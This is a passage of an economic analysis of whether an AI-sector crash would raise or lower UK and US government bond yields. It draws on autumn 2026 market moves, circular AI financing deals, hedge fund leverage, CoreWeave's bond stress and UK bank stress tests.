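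In April 2025, President Trump announced much higher tariffs than investors had expected. Treasury yields fell for two days on fears of recession, then rose for a week while the dollar fell, which is unusual in a panic. Tariffs raise prices, so investors could not count on the Fed to cut interest rates. Hedge funds were closing leveraged trades, and some investors wondered whether foreigners still wanted American assets. The pressure eased after Trump suspended many of the tariffs.

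Three of these jumps in yields ended within weeks because a central bank bought bonds or a government reversed its policy. The euro zone debt crisis is the main modern example of weak growth and public debt raising yields for much longer. The ten-year Italian yield rose from under 5% in spring 2011 to more than 7% that November, and investors stayed nervous until the ECB promised in 2012 to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. Unlike Italy, Britain and the United States can create the currency they borrow in, although doing so while inflation is high would bring other problems.

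### Why yields rose in 2026

*The AI Collapse Is Here* (Waters, 2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield peaked at 5.365% on 7 October, its highest since 2002. British yields also reached new highs. A month before the Treasury peak, Investment Week's *What the government bond sell-off means for UK investors* (2026) had reported gilt yields at their highest since 1998. A crash could reverse the rise in yields if it was caused by expected policy rates, but would add to it if it was caused by worries about public debt.

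Higher expected policy rates accounted for most of the rise in UK yields, and in November the Bank of England attributed those higher expectations to energy prices and resilient growth. Fiscal and political uncertainty had contributed more in some other countries, especially France.

Part of that growth depended on AI investment. An AI crash would therefore weaken one of the two reasons for expecting higher UK rates, but energy prices could still keep rates up.

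In *The Global Bond Market Blows Up* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks reached a similar conclusion by a different method when yields jumped on 23 September, two days before the Committee met. He used forward yields, the rates implied today for lending that starts in the future. If a ten-year bond yields 5% and a twenty-year bond yields 5.5%, the implied rate for the second ten years is about 6%, because 5% and 6% average 5.5%. News about the next few interest rate decisions should move the ten-year yield but hardly change the rate for the second decade, whereas lasting doubts about public debt should change both.

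On that day, stronger-than-expected business surveys led investors to expect more Fed rate rises. Two-year and ten-year yields rose in most countries, while forward yields were fairly stable. Long-term yields rose more in France, Italy and Greece, which have high debts. The French ten-year yield rose by more than the US one, even though the strongest data came from the US.

Brooks concludes from this that the distinction between growth and fiscal worries makes no practical difference, because good news about growth was enough to hurt indebted governments. The distinction matters a lot, though, for predicting the effects of an AI crash. Bad news about growth would lower expected interest rates everywhere, but it would also make high debts harder to sustain, so French yields might fall less than German yields, or not at all.

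Comments from the ECB in September caused losses on hedge funds' bets on sterling interest rates and forced some funds to close their positions, although funds were rebuilding the bets by 22 September (Becker, 2026, *Hedge funds reload UK rates bets after euro-led rout*). Foreign news can therefore move British rates through funds that trade in both markets. Gilt yields fell on 17 September, when the Bank of England held interest rates and proposed to stop selling long-dated gilts (Lyon, 2026, *Borrowing costs fall after Bank 'surprises' markets with bond sale change*).

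The fall in yields after the Budget of 28 October is harder to explain by expected rates alone. The government raised its planned gilt sales to £250.6 billion, which would normally push yields up. Deutsche Bank estimates that ten-year gilt yields instead fell by almost a quarter of a point over the next two weeks, further than American or German yields (EconoTimes, *UK Gilt Yields Fall More Than Peers After Budget, Deutsche Bank Says*, 2026). Investors had apparently been demanding some extra return in case the Budget went badly, and that premium could come back if an AI crash upset the government's forecasts. But the premium seems to have been modest, which is consistent with the Bank of England's view that expected rates were the main cause.

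### The sell-off in French bonds

France had the year's clearest case of leveraged funds making a rise in yields worse. On 1 October, investors sold French bonds after the country's fiscal watchdog called the government's budget proposals too optimistic. The next day the ten-year French yield was 1.54 percentage points above the German one, the widest gap since 2011, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund trade unwinds amplify French bond market rout*.

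Several hedge funds had bought French bonds and combined them with interest rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a variable short-term rate. Suppose a fund borrows to buy a French bond yielding 4% and agrees to pay a fixed 3.5% in a swap. The short-term rate it receives roughly covers the cost of its loan, so it earns the half-point difference. The swap gains value when the ECB raises interest rates, which offsets the bond's loss, but it doesn't protect the fund if the bond falls because investors lose confidence in France. If the gap between the bond's yield and the swap's fixed rate widened by a quarter of a point, the fund would lose about 2% of the bond's price, which at 20 times leverage would again be 40% of its capital.

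As losses grew, funds sold bonds to get out of the trade, and the gap widened further. Marion Le Morhedec, chief investment officer for fixed income at the asset manager Fidelity International, estimated that hedge funds could account for around half of the recent moves in the gap between French and German yields. In its November report, the Bank of England said only that market contacts had suggested hedge funds' deleveraging contributed to the rise, and did not estimate by how much.

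Hedge funds dispute how much they are to blame. Jiri Krol of the Alternative Investment Management Association, which represents them, warned against drawing broad conclusions from anecdotes. He has a point, because Le Morhedec's figure is one investor's estimate and the budget had given everyone a reason to sell. Central banks, pension funds and banks used to buy more of this debt, and hedge funds have replaced them, so French yields might have been higher to begin with without hedge funds.

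Lenders stayed calm during the hedge fund sell-off. French repo rates settled at about 0.12 percentage points above the ECB's deposit rate, only slightly above their three-month average, according to Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off*. The funds were selling because of losses, and few had trouble renewing their loans. Benoit Gerard, a strategist at Natixis, said a real bond crisis would show up early in the repo market. A cut in France's credit rating could cause such a crisis, because some lenders would no longer accept French bonds as security. The higher yields attracted other investors, including the insurer Standard Life, which bought some of the bonds.

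The Bank found that little of the trouble spread to other bond markets, including gilts. The gap between buying and selling prices for gilts stayed within its historical range, and hedge funds had reduced their net repo borrowing somewhat since July. But leverage was still high by past standards. The ECB also warned in November that global hedge funds could amplify swings in European government bonds (Hedgeweek, *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility*).

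The French episode supports the Committee's claim that leverage can enlarge a rise in yields. It had little to do with AI, so it doesn't support the claim that an AI crash would start such a rise.

### Bond yields when AI shares fell

The most direct evidence comes from several sharp drops in AI shares between October and early December 2026. During most of these drops, investors bought US government bonds.

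| Date | Shares | Ten-year US yield | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | AI-related shares fell sharply | Down 0.09 points to 5.10% | Two inflation reports were higher than expected |
| 22 October | Nasdaq down 2.6% | Down 0.19 points to 4.95% | Fighting escalated in the Middle East and France's troubles continued |
| 30 October | Nasdaq down 2.9% | Down 0.06 points to 4.93% | Oil reached a six-month high |
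| Week to 20 November | Nasdaq ended the week about 18% below its October high | Down 0.23 points to 4.92% | Trade tensions and persistent inflation |
| 2 December | Nasdaq 100 futures down 1% | Up to 5.07% | Traders expected at least three Fed rate rises by the end of 2027 |

Yields fell on 15 October, which Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, called remarkable because high inflation should have pushed them up. MarketWatch's *Traders pile into bonds and defensive stocks* (2026) described bonds as heading for their biggest one-day rally in at least a year. The thirty-year yield fell by 0.10 percentage points, and the two-year yield fell only slightly. Investors were probably looking for safety or expecting weaker growth in later years, because a change in expectations for the Fed's next few meetings would have moved the two-year yield most.

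A week later the two-year yield fell almost as much as the ten-year, so that time the fall came mostly from lower expected Fed rates. The ten-year yield had its largest daily move since March 2023, when regional American banks were failing. MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026) lists several causes, including doubts about AI, the Middle East, France, and investors closing bets on higher yields. It is unclear how much of the 0.19-point fall was due to AI.

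The cause was clearer on 30 October, after Intel, Amazon and Alphabet reported how much cash they were using. Treasury prices rose even though oil was getting more expensive, while gold, another traditional refuge, fell to a one-year low, according to AsiaOne's *Stocks fall on AI cash burn worries while bonds rally with oil* (2026).

In *The stock market faces a worrying scenario* (Brady, 2026), the wealth manager Bruce Lee says, "There should be a flight to safety and I don't see it." By then the S&P 500 was more than 11% below its October high, yet the ten-year yield was still close to 5%. Brady also reports that America's trading partners bought 60% fewer Treasuries in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Japan, the largest foreign holder, cut its purchases by 99%.

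Lee is right about the level of yields but overlooks how far they had fallen. From the peak on 7 October to 20 November, the ten-year yield fell by about 0.44 points, which raised the price of a ten-year bond by about 3.4%. An investor with equal amounts in the Nasdaq and in Treasuries would have recovered nearly a fifth of the loss on the shares, which is some protection but not much. Nearly all of the fall in the yield came by the end of October. The yield then rose to 5.15% and fell back, ending the next three weeks almost where it had started. EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.23 percentage point in week* (2026) gives the November figures.

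The Fed seems to have been the main obstacle to lower yields. On 1 December market prices fully reflected a quarter-point rise on 9 December, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). Yields rose that day because shares had recovered and fewer investors wanted the safety of government bonds. The next day, the ten-year yield passed 5% even though AI shares were under pressure, as EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026) reports. One morning is weak evidence, but it shows that bad news for AI companies does not always outweigh the prospect of higher interest rates.

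Cheaper oil alone didn't bring yields down either. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from nearly $118 a barrel on 30 October to about $96 on 2 December, but the ten-year yield ended slightly higher. American demand was evidently still strong enough for investors to expect rate rises. The falls in share prices up to then had hardly weakened that demand, but a real AI crash would. Yields might therefore drop much further in a crash than they did in the autumn.

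### When each direction is likelier

Yields are more likely to fall if the crash starts with disappointing AI profits and inflation is low enough for central banks to cut interest rates. American and German bonds would benefit most. The fall would be larger if AI investment had been keeping interest rates higher, as the Bank of England suspects.

Yields are more likely to rise if energy prices keep inflation high. If the Bank of England could not cut Bank Rate, even a small increase in the term premium would raise gilt yields. If investors came to expect Bank Rate to be one percentage point lower for three years, the premium would have to rise by more than 0.3 percentage points to push up the ten-year yield, but by only more than 0.1 to push up the thirty-year yield. High debt, a disputed budget and weak foreign demand would all make the premium more likely to exceed that low thirty-year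 threshold.

Forced selling requires narrower conditions. Funds would have to lose money on shares faster than they gained on bonds, or their lenders would have to withdraw. It could then happen in the first days of a crash, even in a country with sound finances. Central banks have usually been able to end it by buying bonds. Doing so would be more awkward while they were raising interest rates, although the Bank of England did both in 2022 by keeping its purchases small and temporary.

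For the UK, the evidence slightly favours lower ten-year yields after an AI crash. Most of the rise in yields in 2026 reflects higher expected policy rates, which a crash would probably reduce. But the ten-year gilt yield was already high, at 5.195% on 27 November, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). After a moderate fall, the government would still pay far more on new debt than on most of the debt it was replacing, just as its tax revenue weakened. The public finances could therefore deteriorate as the Committee fears, even without the rise in yields it fears.

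### What would settle it

The autumn's evidence is mostly American, but the Committee is responsible for Britain's financial stability. Economists could track gilt yields minute by minute around news that affected AI companies and little else, such as disappointing earnings. If yields consistently fell after such bad news, the case that a crash would lower them would be much stronger. Daily figures are less useful because they also reflect news about oil, budgets and interest rates.

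They could also look at which yields moved. If two-year gilt yields fell and the forward rate for the second decade rose, investors would be expecting rate cuts while worrying more about debt. They could compare gilt yields with swap rates of the same maturity too, because a swap involves no lending to the government. A widening gap would point to the supply of gilts, doubts about the public finances or forced selling.

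The Bank would need to match hedge funds' gilt sales with their losses on shares and their repo borrowing to tell forced selling from ordinary selling. It already collects data on individual repo loans. If the funds that lost most on AI shares in November also sold the most gilts, the link the Committee fears would exist, even though the sales were too small to raise yields. If their gilt sales were unrelated to their losses, it would be harder to argue that a larger crash would spread that way.

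## Would several risks strike at once?

AI shares, AI debt and the funds that lend to AI companies are closely linked, so the failure of one important AI company would probably hurt all three. The link between AI and government bonds looks much weaker. When AI shares fell in autumn 2026, US bond yields mostly fell too, and the Bank of England found that little stress spread between markets. But no large AI borrower defaulted that autumn, and a bigger shock could force investors to sell assets they were able to keep during that fall.

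### How links change the odds

Take again two risks that each have a 10% chance of striking in a given year, here an AI crash and a jump in government borrowing costs. If they are unrelated, both strike in 1% of years. Correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. For two risks with the same probability p and a correlation of r:

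Probability of both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives:

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%

The two risks would then strike in the same year about once every 18 years instead of once every 100. Each would still strike once a decade on average, so the share of years with neither would rise from 81% to 85.5%. Because linked risks produce more quiet years as well as more terrible ones, a run of quiet years is poor evidence that the links are weak.

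It matters whether risks strike together because their losses use up the same capital. An insurer with capital of 10 that would lose 6 from either event would survive one but not both. The correlation leaves its average yearly loss unchanged at 1.2, but makes it five and a half times as likely to fail.

Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it could be negative. At −0.1, both risks would strike in only 0.1% of years. The bond rallies of October 2026 suggest that an AI crash and a rise in US yields may be negatively correlated, at least when the fall in shares is moderate. A high correlation is more plausible for AI shares and AI debt, because both depend on the same profits.

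Risks can coincide because one causes the other or because a common shock, such as expensive energy, causes both. A cyberattack could also be a common shock. In November the Bank of England said that more capable AI models were making such attacks a greater threat to financial stability, and that firms were becoming more interconnected because they relied on the same technology and suppliers. Limits on borrowing by investment funds could stop losses on shares from spreading to bonds, but would do little about an oil shortage.

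### A circular deal, from investment to default

In a circular deal, an AI supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it, directly or through another company. The example below is invented, but its proportions are roughly those the IMF found in real deals.

A chipmaker buys $3 billion of new shares in an AI developer. The developer promises to rent computing power from a cloud company for seven years at $2 billion a year, or $14 billion in all. To provide the computing power, the cloud company sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own one data centre. The vehicle borrows $6.5 billion from bond funds, a private credit fund and an insurer, using the building, the chips and the developer's rental contract as security. It spends about $4.4 billion of the loan on chips from the same chipmaker.

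On paper, the project's yearly rent covers its costs. Running costs take $0.5 billion. If the vehicle repays its debt in equal instalments over seven years at 9% interest, it needs another $1.3 billion a year, which leaves $0.2 billion.

The cash flows are less reassuring. The chipmaker paid $3 billion for the developer's shares and perhaps $1.3 billion to make the chips, which it sold for $4.4 billion, so it has its money back and owns part of the developer. Nearly all the new money came from the lenders. The developer could pay its first eighteen months of rent from the chipmaker's investment even if it had no customers, so the lenders would learn very little from a clean payment record.

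Now suppose the developer spends much of the cash on research and goes bankrupt after a year. The chipmaker loses its $3 billion stake, and the cloud company loses $12 billion of promised rent. The vehicle still owes $5.8 billion and must find a new tenant while other developers are cutting back. If it can charge only half the old rent, it has $0.5 billion a year left after running costs. Six years of that income is worth about $2.2 billion today at 9% interest. Unless the building is worth something afterwards, the lenders lose $3.6 billion, more than 60% of what they are owed.

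Jason Wu of the IMF has called the threat from circular AI deals a "triple whammy", according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

The default would also hurt companies that never dealt with the developer. The vehicle's chips would become available cheaply, pushing down the rent that every other data centre can charge and making other lenders' security less valuable. The chipmaker would lose orders and have less money to support its remaining customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the Bank drew attention to Nvidia's role in supporting companies throughout the AI supply chain.

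The losses could stop earlier. If the developer had plenty of paying customers, a competitor might buy it and take over the contract. If a hyperscaler had guaranteed the rent, it would repay the lenders and bear the loss itself. It could easily afford one such loss, but perhaps not twenty in a year. Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, as aircraft makers have for decades, and the arrangement works as long as enough money eventually comes in from outside the companies involved.

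The 14 deals that Vamvakidis and Wu describe average about $21 billion of equity, $46 billion of debt and $100 billion of promised revenue. Investors and lenders put up 68 cents for every dollar of promised revenue. If customers paid a third less than agreed, the revenue wouldn't cover the original investment, even before running costs. The likelihood of this depends on customers' rights to cancel or renegotiate, which outsiders often can't check.

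### What the debt figures count

Some of the large sums cited in discussions of AI debt are one year's borrowing, while others are everything a group of companies owes or has promised.

| Amount | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Debt that AI-related borrowers issued worldwide | January to early September 2026 |
| More than $305 billion | AI-related bonds that the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue | All of 2026 |
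| Just over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Outstanding in November 2026 |
| $300 billion, $650 billion and $1.4 trillion | Equity, debt and promised revenue in 14 circular deals | Since 2023 |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. A bond that Meta sold in March belongs in each of the first three rows. If a hyperscaler promises to rent a data centre from a smaller company, the promise is part of the $4 trillion, and whatever the smaller company borrows on the basis of that promise is part of the $450 billion.

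The $4 trillion, the figure easiest to misread, is a total of commitments, not an estimate of losses. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) lists the commitments included, and Faisal names the six companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. A company that agrees to pay $15 billion over 15 years for a data centre gets the use of the building in return, and may need to pay only $1 billion a year. Guarantees normally cost nothing until the companies they cover start to fail, and by then the hyperscalers' own income would probably be under pressure.

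The $305 billion is about 8% of the bonds that companies with strong credit ratings will issue worldwide in 2026. By late November the hyperscalers had sold more than $300 billion of bonds in nine currencies, so they needed to borrow little more to reach the Bank's projection.

All of these sums are likely to grow. According to the Bank of England, analysts expected in December 2025 that the hyperscalers would invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion. The Bank expects AI companies to need more outside finance in 2027 and to borrow from more kinds of lender, Morningstar reports.

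### The lenders they have in common

A pension fund that owned American shares and corporate bonds used to have most of its AI risk in the shares, but that is changing quickly. The five largest hyperscalers made up 3% of outstanding investment-grade dollar bonds at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of those issued between January and early May 2026. JP Morgan expected technology to overtake banking as the largest sector in that market by the end of the year. The change is more abrupt among riskier bonds. AI companies made up 1% of one high-yield index at the end of 2025 and 41% of new issuance in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that only replaced old ones.

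Private credit funds have also shifted toward AI. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, estimated that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The 34% seems to refer to new deals, since the Bank described AI's share of outstanding private credit as low at the start of 2026. The private credit market was worth $1.5–2 trillion in 2024, and banks had given the funds $220 billion in credit lines, according to a training company, AI CERTs, which summarised a Financial Stability Board report.

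Those credit lines can carry losses back to banks, though a fund's investors lose money first. A fund might hold £100 million of loans, financed with £70 million from investors and £30 million from a bank. If the loans lose a fifth of their value, the investors lose £20 million, or 29% of their money, and the bank loses nothing, though it may still lend the fund less. The Bank of England collected data on around 180 private credit funds and 85 private equity funds, which buy stakes in companies. About half of all these funds appeared to have borrowed little or nothing against their assets.

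Withdrawals by fund investors can also cause trouble. American private credit funds for wealthy individuals typically limit total withdrawals to 5% of the fund each quarter, and several reached their limits in early 2026. If holders of 20% of a fund want to leave, it takes a year to pay them all. The limit saves the fund from selling loans in a hurry, but it gives nervous investors a reason to ask for their money early, and those who need cash at once must sell other assets. In the UK, just under a quarter of private credit by value is in funds that allow regular withdrawals.

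Vamvakidis and Wu warn that insurers and pension funds have bought more assets that they can't sell quickly and rely more heavily on the same asset managers. These institutions also use more derivatives, contracts that can require cash payments within a day when prices move. An insurer that needs £50 million by tomorrow can't raise it by selling a data-centre loan, so it sells gilts or shares. If one manager advises ten such clients, all ten may sell the same assets. AI losses could reach government bonds this way even if no hedge fund were involved. British life insurers still hold only modest amounts of private credit, though some plan to hold more.

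Many of these lenders are also relying on the same assumption, that today's data centres will suit future chips. Most of the debt has paid for buildings, not chips, and often runs for more than ten years. If the next generation of chips needs more power or cooling than existing data centres can supply, tenants may leave long before the owners have repaid their loans. Lending to several different companies offers little protection against this risk.

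One real offset is that private credit funds and other risky lenders have lent heavily to software companies, whose business AI threatens. If AI disappoints, a fund may lose money on data centres while its software loans become safer, and if AI does very well, the reverse may happen. How much this helps depends on what each fund owns, and it would help less in a panic, when investors sell everything risky.

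Lenders often learn which exposures they share only after a borrower defaults. First Brands, an American car-parts company, and Tricolor, which sold and financed used cars, both collapsed in 2025. Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender, followed in February 2026. Banks and investment funds had lent to these companies through complicated structures that may have helped to hide alleged fraud, and some British banks lost money. None of the failures led to a crisis, but the borrowers were tiny compared with the AI companies now using similarly complicated structures.

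Some banks are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered AI-related loans to other investors, and the Spanish bank BBVA was considering a deal to transfer the risk on about €500 million of data-centre loans. But if a bank also lends to the fund that takes on the risk, part of the loss could come back to the bank.

Governments need some of the same investors as technology companies. A technology company can put off a bond sale when markets are bad, but the US Treasury can't. Wolf Street (2026), a financial blog, estimates that the Treasury auctions $500–600 billion of short-term bills a week, mostly to replace bills falling due.

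### Borrowing to buy shares

Hedge funds' borrowing from prime brokers to buy shares reached a record in June 2026. Market contacts had told the Bank of England that more of the money was going into a few sectors, particularly semiconductors. When funds own the same shares, sales by one fund cause losses for the others.

Leveraged exchange-traded funds add to the selling. In the United States they had about $200 billion in June. If all of that was investors' money and every fund promised double the daily return, a 5% fall in the shares they hold would force them to sell $20 billion of shares the same day to restore that leverage. This is small compared with the American market as a whole, where ordinary share funds hold about $15 trillion, but it could matter a lot for a few chipmakers' shares near the end of a day when prices are falling. The Bank compared the pattern with the sell-off of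 summer 2024, when forced trades made share prices swing much more than the news seemed to justify.

This kind of borrowing mainly deepens a fall in AI shares. The losses could spread to government bonds through hedge funds that own both shares and gilts, or through the banks that lend to them. In an earlier Bank exercise, many funds said they would have to close positions if banks cut their repo lending. A bank that had just lost money on loans to buy chip shares might well cut its repo lending. This would affect hedge funds almost at once, because they mostly borrow against gilts for a week or less.

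### Autumn 2026

Government bonds were already under strain when AI shares began to fall in October. French bonds had sold off at the start of the month, and the ten-year US yield had peaked on 7 October. These conditions made contagion about as likely as the Committee could have feared, short of a major default.

CoreWeave came under pressure first. Its bonds and shares fell sharply on 14 October, and a fund that tracks American high-yield bonds slipped into a loss for the year, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Bonds it issued in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by the end of that week, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. Refinancing all of that debt at rates 5.3 percentage points higher would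 add $1.9 billion a year to its interest costs.

Investors watch CoreWeave as an early warning for other AI companies, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) called the week one of the clearest market tests yet of private credit's lending to AI.

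Investors were treating CoreWeave as a special case, and borrowing was expensive for other risky American companies mainly because government yields were high. The average yield on risky American corporate bonds reached 8.41% on 14 October, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). The ten-year Treasury yield was about 5.2% that day, so risky companies were paying only around 3.2 percentage points more than the government, compared with more than 15 points in late 2008.

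By early November CoreWeave's bond yield was above 16%, and insuring its debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, according to Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*. Insuring the strongest AI companies' debt had also become more expensive, but from a low level. Political obstacles to building data centres seem to have been part of the reason. By late November some CoreWeave bonds traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%.

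Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week to 20 November. In about the same week, SpaceX agreed a $32 billion debt deal to pay for access to chips. So strong borrowers could still raise large sums while shares were falling, although some private credit funds had become choosier about data-centre loans.

### Resilience, or too small a shock?

The autumn's events can be read as evidence that the risks are less strongly linked than the Committee fears. Within two months, investors lost trillions of dollars, a well-known AI borrower fell into distress, energy was expensive and French bonds were in trouble. Yet lenders distinguished weak companies from strong ones, hedge funds reduced their borrowing without disrupting the gilt market, and bond prices mostly rose when AI shares fell.

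The earlier probabilities can be used to judge how much weight to give that. With a correlation of 0.5, the second risk strikes in 55% of the years when the first one does. If the two are unrelated, it strikes in 10%. Suppose someone thought these two cases equally likely before the autumn, and counts the fall in AI shares as the first risk striking without the second, a government bond crisis. The chance of that outcome was 45% if the risks are correlated and 90% if they are unrelated. The probability that person gives to the correlation should therefore fall substantially, from one in two to one in three, but this doesn't rule it out.

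If the fall was too small to count as a risk striking, it is weak evidence about whether several risks would strike at once. The Nasdaq ended the worst week about 18% below its October high and then partly recovered. In the AI crash that Bank staff modelled for the July report, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest companies pay to borrow, compared with governments, rises by 3.5 percentage points.

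Forced selling often starts only after losses pass a limit. A fund that must close its positions when it has lost 20% of its capital may sell nothing after losing 15%, and everything after losing 21%. An estimate of the sales in a large fall, based on those that followed a moderate one, would then be far too low. Losses on private loans are also slow to appear, because the loans have no daily market price and fund managers estimate their value. Some of October's damage may not become public until 2027.

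Neither the Bank's model nor the autumn's events show what happens when a deep fall in AI shares coincides with a bond market that has stopped working properly. In the model, the gilt and Treasury markets kept working, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not.

The autumn is reasonably good evidence that a fall of around a fifth in AI shares doesn't by itself set off a crisis in other markets. It is weak evidence about what would happen if they fell by nearly half, or if a company that many others depend on failed. The Committee nevertheless became more worried in November, mainly because AI financing had kept growing and become less transparent. Sceptics can fairly object that nothing could count against a warning if calm and turbulent markets both count in its favour. Meeting that objection requires deciding beforehand what evidence would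 count against the warning.

### What data would decide

The most useful record would be a list of who has lent to AI companies, against what collateral and with whose guarantee. Lenders could then add up their direct and indirect exposure to one developer or chipmaker. A single default would be far more dangerous than the autumn's events suggest if the same few companies guaranteed most of the debt, and less dangerous if the guarantees came from many companies with large profits unrelated to AI.

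To assess circular deals, investors need to know how much of each AI developer's revenue comes from customers not funded by its suppliers or investors, and how much of the $1.4 trillion the customers could cancel. The rents and resale prices of older chips would show whether the collateral behind different loans loses value at the same time. In July the Bank found mixed evidence on this, because shortages were keeping old chips useful but rapid improvements threatened to make them obsolete.

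Regulators could test whether losses spread through common lenders by comparing funds that owned CoreWeave's bonds in October with similar funds that did not. If the owners cut lending to unrelated companies or sold other assets while the other funds did not, losses do spread this way. If both groups behaved alike even after the bonds had lost a quarter of their value, the effect is probably weak for losses of that size.

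The Bank of England is running an exercise on private markets with 46 banks, insurers, fund managers and other institutions, and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027. Each institution says what it would do in a severe downturn, and the Bank then works out how those actions would affect the others. But the exercise focuses on loans to British companies and excludes infrastructure and most lending against physical assets, so it may miss much of the debt used to finance data centres.

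The Bank also has only a limited view of who ultimately owns gilts, incomplete data on funds based abroad and a partial picture of the risks that hedge funds take. But it asks fund managers how large a loss they would accept before selling. If most named figures well above their losses in November, the calm of the autumn would be a poor guide to a real crash. If many had already passed their limits and still sold few gilts, the case for a strong link between AI shares and British government borrowing costs would be much weaker.

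## Could the UK financial system absorb the losses?

British banks could probably absorb the losses from an AI crash, because they have passed a stress test that assumed a much deeper recession than an AI crash seems likely to cause. The gilt market is more vulnerable because it depends on loans to hedge funds, which lenders could cut off in a panic. Reforms meant to make those loans safer are probably years away. The Bank of England could cut interest rates or buy gilts, but both would be harder while inflation was high.

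### The banks' stress test

In September the Committee judged that British banks had enough capital and plenty of liquidity, meaning cash and assets they can quickly turn into cash. The banks were also very profitable. Their return on tangible equity, roughly profit as a share of shareholders' money, rose to 17.1% in the second quarter, according to Financial News. Profits this high can cover a lot of bad loans before a bank has to use its capital.

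Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A £100 mortgage might count as £15, a £100 loan to a weak company as £100 or more, and £100 of gilts as nothing. The best-quality capital, common equity tier 1 (CET1), is mostly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept.

The last full stress test of the seven largest lenders, published in December 2025, assumed a severe supply shock. In that scenario, UK output fell by 5% and world output by 2%, house prices fell by 28%, unemployment reached 8.5% and Bank Rate rose to 8%. The banks' combined CET1 ratio dropped from about 14.5% of risk-weighted assets to about 11%, and none had to raise capital. The Bank of England concluded that the banking system could support households and businesses even under stress.

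An AI crash would probably do less damage to output than the stress test scenario. Even in the IMF's harshest AI scenario, the world economy still grows by about 2% a year, whereas in the stress test it shrinks.

An AI crash would hit share prices hardest, and British banks own few shares. In the scenario that Bank staff modelled in July, American shares fall by 45%. A fall in house prices of that size would hurt the banks far more, because they have lent well over £1 trillion on mortgages. The fall in shares would cause them losses mainly on loans to hedge funds and to companies that could no longer raise money.

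The test may overstate the banks' strength because its scenario has higher interest rates, which increase what banks earn on loans and so offset some of their losses. They would lose that benefit if an AI crash brought rates down. However, the Bank ran a simpler exercise in 2024 that included a slump with falling rates, and the banks were strong enough to withstand that too.

In June the Bank of England reported that British households and companies owed little by historical standards and that banks were not restricting lending to protect their capital. The most exposed borrowers were poorer households and smaller, heavily indebted companies, particularly those that relied on private credit.

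### Releasing the buffer

The Committee kept the countercyclical capital buffer at 2% of risk-weighted assets in September. Banks can use their buffers without breaking the law, but they then face automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. A bank that has lost money may cut its lending to avoid those limits.

Take a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in the UK, and a CET1 requirement of 11% including buffers. It starts with £12 billion of capital and loses £2 billion in a crash. The remaining £10 billion supports fewer assets than the bank has:

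£10 billion / 0.11 ≈ £91 billion

The bank would have to shed £9 billion of risk-weighted assets, most easily by refusing to renew loans. If the Committee cut the buffer to zero, the requirement would fall to 9%:

£10 billion / 0.09 ≈ £111 billion

With a lower buffer, the bank can renew its loans and make some new ones. In March 2020, the Committee cut the buffer from 1% to zero and said the change could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

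Releasing the buffer adds no capital, though, so it works only if banks are willing to let their capital ratios fall. They may be unwilling if they expect regulators to demand the capital again soon. In June, Committee members acknowledged that several obstacles kept banks from using their buffers. They said banks might therefore be holding extra capital above their buffers, which reduces lending even in normal times. They also said banks might need several years to rebuild their buffers after a crisis.

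The Prudential Regulation Authority also intends to make a second buffer releasable, the extra capital that banks must hold if their failure would seriously damage the British economy. The Bank would lower the pass mark in its stress tests to match, since banks would otherwise have to rebuild the capital to pass the next test. The Committee eventually wants to replace the various buffers with a single buffer that it can release in a crisis.

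With risks rising, the Committee could have raised the buffer in September. But the buffer is meant to cover losses on lending in the UK, where debts are low, and much of the danger from AI lies in foreign share and bond markets.

### How the gilt repo reforms would work

The gilt market can run short of finance even when banks are well capitalised. When funds sell gilts in a panic, dealers (mostly large banks) buy them and need repo loans to pay for them. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026), Bank official Matt Roberts-Sklar said that strains in repo made it harder for dealers to do this in March 2020. In a Bank exercise that simulated a severe market shock, demand for repo loans could exceed what dealers were willing and able to lend.

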